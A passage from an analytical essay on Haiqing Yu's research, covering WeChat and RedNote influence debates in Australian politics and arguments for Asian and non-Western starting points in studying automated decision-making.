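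ASPI found evidence that the Party owned or financially supported four organisations, including Nan Hai, which also conflicts with Sun and Yu's statement that the outlets are "not funded by any government". But Joske and colleagues say that the Party directly controls few outlets, and they found little contact between the Party and three of the ten most popular accounts. They did not measure the effect on readers, and they left out chat groups, where Sun and Yu did much of their fieldwork.

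The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what counts as influence. ASPI mainly argues that the Party shapes the incentives of the whole market through WeChat's rules and pressure on advertisers. Sun and Yu say that editors respond to incentives for commercial reasons. Both can be true. An editor who drops a story to save her account is making a business decision. Her readers miss the story whatever her motive, but her motive matters if the Australian government is deciding whether to treat her as a foreign agent.

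Sun and Yu have a weaker answer to concerns about surveillance, because a news account's commercial motives don't affect what happens to a user's private messages. Chinese law obliges organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, and Joske and colleagues think the political information on WeChat must be an irresistible target. They show that Tencent could supply this information, but not that it has supplied any from Australia.

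ASPI's researchers wanted Australia to hold every platform to the same standards and exclude any company that refused to meet them. They did not ask for an immediate ban. The Department of Home Affairs contributed A$230,000 towards the work, which is a reason for caution about recommendations that would expand the government's role, but other researchers can check the registration records.

### What the Senate recommended and the government did

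The committee reported on 1 August 2023. It considered blanket bans on WeChat and TikTok but preferred transparency rules, according to *WeChat in line for ban inquiry*, a news report from the time. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report of the Select Committee on Foreign Interference through Social Media*, a guide by parliamentary researchers, sets out the 17 recommendations. Large platforms would have to disclose what they censor and any government directions about content, or pay fines. The home affairs minister could ban a repeat offender as a last resort. The committee also asked the government to consider banning WeChat from federal government devices, as it had already done with TikTok, and to support independent journalism in foreign languages.

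Tencent weakened its case when WeChat declined several invitations to a public hearing and did not directly answer 53 written questions. Labor and Greens senators still objected to rules for particular platforms, which they compared to whack-a-mole.

In its reply of June 2024, the Australian Government (2024) merely "noted" the proposal on devices, so Sun and Yu got the outcome they wanted on the ban. The government supported foreign-language journalism in principle, citing A$45 million over four years for SBS to expand its services in Chinese and Arabic. It also supported transparency rules in principle and pointed to a planned misinformation law that was meant to make platforms more open. It withdrew that bill in November 2024, as Yang, Heemsbergen and Fordyce note in *Contextualizing critical disinformation during the 2023 Voice referendum on WeChat* (2025).

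### WeChat and RedNote in the 2025 election

The best recent evidence comes from a study that tracked politics on WeChat and on RedNote, a Chinese app similar to Instagram, before the federal election of May 2025. Fan Yang of the University of Melbourne led the team, which included Robbie Fordyce of Monash University and Luke Heemsbergen of Deakin University. Yang also belongs to ADM+S, but the study is not Yu's.

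Yang and her colleagues wrote in Asia Times that they saw 319 Liberal advertisements on WeChat between October 2024 and April 2025, along with 68 from Labor and 258 from independents. WeChat forbids political advertising, but candidates got around the ban by paying Chinese-language outlets between a few hundred and several thousand dollars to carry their material. Neither app has a public register of advertisements, so the totals cover only what the team saw, and nobody outside the deals knows how much the candidates spent.

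This fits Sun and Yu's description of the outlets as businesses, but also shows the damage chasing clicks can do. *How election misinformation spreads on Chinese social media*, published in Information Age, describes an article that AFN Daily posted on WeChat in March under a furious headline. Readers scrolled past four advertisements, including one for a Liberal candidate, to reach a claim that Labor had naturalised 12,500 mostly Indian new citizens for political gain. A minister had already refuted this claim in February. The team found that commercial and domestic political interests drove such content, and ruled out the parties themselves as its authors.

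More than 20 Australian politicians used RedNote, but the app hid many of their accounts. Yang said in the ADM+S Centre's *Chinese social media platform RedNote a new battleground ahead of federal election* (2025) that someone searching for a politician by name might not find the account. Voters could not tell what was missing. Hiding accounts also made it hard for the Australian Electoral Commission to find unauthorised campaign pages. The commission said it monitored social media with limited resources, but Yang's team said the commission did not actively monitor the Chinese platforms.

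In March 2025, before the election, Fordyce said the team had found no evidence of a coordinated campaign to manipulate the platform, apart from the effect of China's rules on what people may discuss. He had just been discussing the 2023 referendum on the Voice, an Indigenous advisory body. His remark therefore does not cover the whole election. WeChat and RedNote also forbid outside automated tools, so researchers had to rely largely on what they could find by hand.

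During Canada's 2025 election, the government's SITE Task Force detected an information operation by Youli-Youmian, WeChat's most popular news account. Its *Information operation on WeChat targeting the 45th General Election* (2025) says that intelligence reporting tied the anonymous account to a Party commission. University researchers do not have such intelligence. Their finding makes a large, obvious foreign campaign in Australia less likely, but it cannot rule out a hidden one.

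The team's earlier work on the Voice referendum also bears on Yu and Sun's warning about vocal minorities. Yang, Heemsbergen and Fordyce collected 262 articles, 20 short videos and 2,715 comments from WeChat. Nearly 92 per cent of comments on the videos favoured No, but the researchers cite other work showing that ethnic Chinese voters leaned towards Yes, so the comments were a misleading guide to the community's vote. The study also makes WeChat look less like a place to learn civics, because one of the most widely shared videos used bad history to argue against Indigenous rights.

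These problems also appeared outside Chinese apps. A study led by Daniel Angus, another ADM+S researcher, found covert campaigning and misleading claims across social media in the same election, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Hidden ads and misleading claims flood election feeds* (2026). His team could collect advertisements directly from voters' phones.

### Which platforms get attention

Australian debate has concentrated on WeChat and TikTok. Wilfred Yang Wang, Jian Lin and Sophie Ping Sun measured this imbalance in an article for the Lowy Institute on 14 April 2026. They counted English-language media coverage and peer-reviewed publications over the five years to March 2025. TikTok had more than 292,000 media mentions, and WeChat had more than 7,500 academic publications. RedNote had 167 media mentions and 89 publications. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, had five media mentions, excluding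 industry reports.

Wang, Lin and Sun argue that platforms attract attention when they fit a story about security and rivalry, while those that people use for transport or shopping go unnoticed despite the data they collect. The contrast is large enough to hold even if the counts are quite inaccurate. The RedNote figure could be too low, however, because the app is also known as Xiaohongshu and a search for one name would miss articles that use only the other. The count also ended just as Australian candidates were starting to campaign on RedNote.

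## The case for Asian and other non-Western starting points

Yu thinks theories of automation, like the debate about platforms, have drawn on too narrow a set of cases. She argues that scholars should build theory from what happens in China instead of using it only as a contrast to the West. She also argues that research on "Chinese" technology must look beyond the People's Republic, and that systems built on English-speaking assumptions leave out many people in the Asia-Pacific. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a reader could agree that a benefits chatbot serves Khmer speakers badly and still doubt that China is a good place to begin a theory.

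### China as a starting point

Yu and Creemers want to treat China as "a starting point in approaching questions of technology and society", whereas writers on Chinese automation often start with what a liberal democracy would do and then list how China differs. They prefer to examine particular practices closely and then ask what these imply for China and for automation elsewhere. They are not offering China as a model for others to copy, and they think it "beside the point", for now, to look for a specifically Chinese approach to ADM.

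A researcher's starting point affects what they notice. Someone who begins with European administrative law will probably ask whether an official or a computer made a decision, and how the person affected can appeal. A researcher who begins in a Chinese neighbourhood office will first see a grid worker typing in records, and will ask how workload and targets affect the data. These pressures can spoil data in Copenhagen or Canberra too, so the question is also worth asking in other countries.

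That is a good reason to study China, but it is not a theory built from China. Yu and Creemers take several of their main concepts from scholars in Europe and North America, including citizen scoring and David Lyon's "social sorting", the way surveillance systems classify people. They use China mostly as a source of cases. Yu's account of social credit as a method comes closer to what she and Creemers propose, because she developed it from the way Chinese officials experiment with a vague goal set by the central government. The account still uses governmentality, a French concept, but researchers could test it wherever local governments run trials for a national government.

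In *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, Schneider and Yu (2025) extend the argument to the region and introduce ten studies of "socio-technical imaginaries", or shared visions of a good future that people expect technology to bring. They draw on the philosopher Yuk Hui, who argues that technology has no single path because every society joins technical activity to its own moral and cosmic order. Schneider and Yu ask what people in Asia imagine for themselves, whereas American and European films often cast the region as an exotic backdrop for robots.

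Diletta Fabiani's study, one of the ten, shows why the question is worth asking and hard to answer. She read Japanese government documents and parliamentary debates from 2021 to 2024. Officials often described AI as inevitable, disruptive and subject to an international race, much as earlier research had found. They also presented it as a remedy for an ageing and shrinking population, and wanted Japan to lead in writing international rules while keeping its own regulation light. Fabiani could tell the local themes from the common ones only by comparing Japan with other places. A researcher who starts in Asia therefore still needs to compare it with the West, but can do so later.

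### Chinese societies in the plural

In February 2023, Yu and Jesper Willaing Zeuthen, of Aalborg University in Denmark, convened a three-day conference at RMIT and online. The call for papers, in ADM+S's *International Conference on Automated Decision-Making and Chinese Societies*, asked researchers to look beyond China "as a singular, unified entity". It used "Chinese societies" for communities that may be moving closer to or away from the People's Republic, and defined them by the "routes (instead of roots)" of migrants, investors and workers.

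Yu calls this "provincialising China". She told Digital Asia Hub that it was partly a response to disagreement among people of Chinese descent about what it means to be Chinese.

Suppose ethnic Chinese engineers in Kuala Lumpur sell credit-scoring software to Malaysian lenders. A study of China's technology would either miss the company or wrongly assume that Beijing controls it, when Malaysian law and lenders would explain far more about it. Yu's approach avoids that mistake but would still call the company Chinese. If the company has no real link to the People's Republic, that label may explain nothing about the software, and it ties the engineers to a country from which they may have tried to separate themselves. The label is most useful when a link to the People's Republic affects what a company does, as with Australian news businesses that publish under WeChat's mainland rules.

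The organisers asked how Chinese communities around the world encounter automation in daily life, and whether China's personal information law would set a global standard. Several of the recorded papers were about the mainland. One, listed in Metacast's *Interdisciplinary Dialogues* (2023), examined how people on the microblogging site Weibo justified social credit. Another, listed in Metacast's *Imaginary Vs Reality* (2023), covered the Chinese app Jinri Toutiao's news algorithm. Two of the keynote speakers, Xin Dai and Mark Andrejevic, later wrote for Yu and Creemers's book, whose ten chapters all concern the People's Republic.

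Yu and Sun's WeChat research follows the conference's programme more closely, although they surveyed only migrants from mainland China. According to ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025*, Yu, Jiaxi Hou and colleagues are preparing a 2027 journal issue on decentralised technologies and global Chinese communities. Hou is an ethnographer and research fellow at RMIT.

### Languages that systems leave out

The Asia-Pacific has about 60 per cent of the world's people and more than 3,000 languages. In the Language and Cultural Diversity project, Yu, Horst and their team ask whom automated systems leave out, and what the region's diversity can teach researchers about digital inclusion in general. In an earlier project description, ADM+S said the project would study culturally and linguistically diverse communities in Australia and communities across the Asia-Pacific, and would move beyond debates that were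 "Anglo-centric and superpowers-focused".

A system can exclude people without any rule against them. Language software learns from examples, and it makes more mistakes in languages for which developers have few. If a welfare office uses the software to sort applications, speakers of those languages get worse decisions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) examines how developers in Southeast Asia are trying to fill such gaps in large language models. *Seeing the Unseen* (2025), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), describes a similar problem in health care. Diagnostic tools work less well for rural patients if digital records underrepresent them, which UNDP calls "algorithmic exclusion".

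These sources make Yu's third claim plausible, but neither they nor her project has yet measured it. The team studies both the systems available and what people do with them. ADM+S lists Digital Asia Hub and the telecommunications company Telstra as partners, along with individual research partners in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines. In 2025 the team held events in Tokyo, Bohol, Hong Kong and Melbourne and published the issue on AI imaginaries. Fieldwork in Sydney, Perth and the wider region was planned for 2026, as were reports on mobile translation tools and on open-source language models in Asia. The ADM+S annual report gives no sample sizes, error rates by language or count of people excluded.

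The figure of 3,000 languages shows how diverse the region is, but it does not measure how many people a system fails, since many speakers of small languages also use a larger one. Languages other than English can also exclude people. A minority-language speaker in China is more likely to struggle with a government app because it is in Mandarin than because it is in English.

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has further trained open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta to improve their grasp of Southeast Asian languages and societies, according to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South*. Local developers improved the models, but they still started with Chinese and American products.

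Hou's fieldwork complicates the goal of inclusion. Since 2016 Hou has spent time with unemployed young men on video apps, rural mothers selling mountain herbs by livestream, and small business owners who turned to cryptocurrency after going bankrupt. In RMIT University's *Jiaxi Hou*, Hou concludes that digital inclusion "isn't an ending, but where new kinds of marginalization begin". The project therefore needs to study what happens to people once a system lets them in, as well as who is left out.

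### Payments in eight countries

Digital lending and payment are good places to look for an answer. Yu is an investigator on the Australian Research Council project Digital Transaction Platforms in Asia, which compares India, Indonesia, China, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and the Philippines. The researchers set out to study how the leading payment platforms work technically and commercially, and how people in each country pay day to day. They also planned a large-scale analysis of market and user data, which could show whether a pattern seen in a few households holds more widely.

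The design suits Yu's argument because it can test whether "Asia" explains anything. If people in Japan and Vietnam use similar platforms differently, the reason must be something narrower than the region. But the project's public descriptions give aims but no findings, even though the grant has ended.

### Translating Asian writers

Yu, Schneider and Hou are also trying to bring work in Asian languages to English-speaking readers through Voices of Asia, a series run jointly by ADM+S and the Leiden Asia Centre. It will publish short essays, interviews and opinion pieces, some translated and others "trans-created", or adapted from the original, according to ADM+S's *Voices of Asia*. The editors want to include journalists, policymakers and technologists as well as academics. The project has been running since May 2026, according to Leiden Asia Centre's *Voices of Asia*, but the first volume,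 on AI and automation, has not yet appeared.

Translation helps scholars who read only English and so cannot tell whether a Chinese or Indonesian writer made the same argument years earlier. But three editors based in Melbourne and Leiden will decide which writers represent a debate, and the contributors they list already have a public platform. A delivery rider who gets his work from an algorithm would appear only if a journalist or scholar wrote about him.

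### Automation outside the technology hubs

The most substantial recent publication from Yu's colleagues is *Decentring Automated Decision-making*, which Horst, Adam Sargent and luke gaspard edited. Haiqing Yu is connected to the report through the Language and Cultural Diversity project, since ADM+S lists it among the project's outputs. She is not an editor or named chapter author, and Yinghua Yu, who is a named chapter author, is a different researcher.

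The editors dispute the idea that a few Western centres invent automated systems and everyone else receives them. Researchers reviewed academic and other literature and interviewed people in six regions, as ADM+S's *Decentering ADM* explains. ADM+S's *New report reveals how Automated Decision-Making is being reshaped across the Global South* (2026) summarises the cases:

- In India, Blue Sky Analytics turns satellite data into information on air quality and wildfires, but government restrictions limit the data it can get.
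- Uganda's Flying Labs uses drones to map landslides and plan refugee settlements.
- Tuvalu is making a digital record of its land and culture in case climate change displaces its people.
- Guangzhou's "Vegetable Basket" platform tracks food from field to table.
- Caribbean artists sell digital tokens of their work abroad and bear the risk when cryptocurrency prices swing.
- Buenos Aires offers public services through Boti, a fairly simple WhatsApp chatbot that the city presents as AI.

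The cases show that people outside the main hubs develop and adapt technology for their own purposes, but they are weaker evidence about automated decisions. Mapping a landslide or selling a digital artwork does not decide anything about a particular person, and Boti, as described, is mainly a channel to services. Six chosen cases also cannot show how common local invention is. The report finds that large companies concentrate their investment in a few cities, such as Bengaluru, Nairobi and Shenzhen.

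Sargent's research on loan apps in India fits the subject better. Kwok, in *Decentering automated decision-making and platformization*, reports a talk in which Sargent described lenders that score borrowers' character from data on their phones. The Indian government promotes digital lending as a way to include people whom banks do not serve. Some fraudulent lenders also copy a borrower's contact list and threaten to shame her before family and friends when she pays late. Borrowers have resisted, for example by applying on someone else's phone to get around scoring that treats men and women differently. The lenders' threats rely on kinship, which supports Yu's attention to local relationships. The case also supports Hou's warning about inclusion.

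### Is "non-Western" too broad?

The term "non-Western" covers both Huawei and a Pacific Island government that buys its equipment. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that China holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 per cent. Patents are a crude measure of power, but China is plainly not an outsider to the industry. Yu recognises this, and told Digital Asia Hub that the Chinese government and companies had been "deepening their hold" on digital information in developing countries.

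"Asian" raises the same problem on a smaller scale. According to The Wire China, Singapore and Indonesia are at opposite ends of Southeast Asia's divide in AI resources. Regulation also differs between countries. In 2023 China issued binding rules for generative AI services, while Japan's ministries relied on voluntary guidelines. In *Betting on (Un)certain Futures*, Chung (2025) compares Asian societies to avoid a simple division into Global North and South.

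Yu has a good reply on China, since she and Creemers refuse to look for one Chinese approach and her conference deliberately used the plural. She is less careful with Asia. Schneider and Yu conclude that "Asian perspectives", rooted in Confucianism, Buddhist ethics and other traditions, value relational ethics, moral governance and social harmony. Their own contributors describe something more varied. Yi Yang found Chinese tech workers satirising their bosses' visions of AI, and Akshaya Kumar traced Indian AI partly to private equity and venture capital. Eight of the ten articles are about East Asia, and Southeast Asia appears mainly through Singapore, so the selection is too narrow to support a claim about what Asians value.

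### When context becomes an excuse

A scholar who asks readers to understand a government on its own terms may end up defending it. Yu came close to this when Digital Asia Hub asked her about pandemic surveillance and she replied that many countries had used it and "China is not alone". Other countries' use of contact-tracing apps does not justify turning protesters' health codes red. But in the same answer she said the health code was open to political manipulation, citing Henan as an example. Yu and Creemers also say that states that govern through data in this way lack public accountability.

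Their attention to context can even sharpen a criticism. They note that Chinese leaders seem to use "rule of law" to mean reducing inconsistency among officials, not placing real legal limits on the state. A reader who missed this might expect a new law to protect people from the government.

Schneider and Yu's list of Asian values is riskier than the comparisons with other countries. Officials in Henan changed people's codes in the name of maintaining stability, which is close to what a government may mean by "social harmony". Researchers who treat harmony simply as an Asian value side with whoever defines it, against the depositors who wanted their money. Schneider and Yu tell researchers to examine which power relations become entrenched, and that advice should apply to the values on their list too. Yu has not fully explained what standard she would use to judge an abuse without starting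 from Western expectations. She and Zeuthen appeal to human rights, which suggests she would keep some of those expectations.

### Whether representation changes how systems are governed

Schneider and Yu say that policymakers who understand local hopes and fears about AI can anticipate conflict and write policies that meet people's needs. They offer this as advice and do not test it. The same knowledge could help a government persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise resist.

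Okolo and Raji provide some evidence that wider participation changes what policies contain. The African Union drew on dozens of experts from the continent for its 2024 AI strategy. The strategy names risks to African values and emphasizes environmental harm, which the region has suffered from mining and oil spills. These categories differ from those in the European Union's AI Act. Because the strategy is not binding, it shows a change in stated priorities but not whether any deployed system works differently.

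Better representation in data does not by itself give people a say in decisions. According to ADM+S, an AI education scheme in Nigeria became a large data-collection project that helped build voice recognition for African languages. Speakers of those languages may get better software but no control over who uses it. The health code is an even clearer example. Chinese companies and officials built it in the language of most of its users, yet the Henan depositors could not stop officials from changing their codes.

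Yu's clearest comment on AI governance beyond social credit is about the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Open source and under control*, Yu (2025) pointed to the paradox of a company that lets others use and modify its models while operating in one of the world's most controlled information environments. She asked who decides what kind of "intelligence" people need. Her other published work is about systems already in use, not AI safety as a separate field. She and Hou planned a 2026 report on language-model policies in Asia.

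Beyond representation, the Language and Cultural Diversity project aims to help community organisations bargain collectively with policymakers. That aim is easier to check than a claim about imaginaries, because people can see whether a migrant association gets an agency to change a system.
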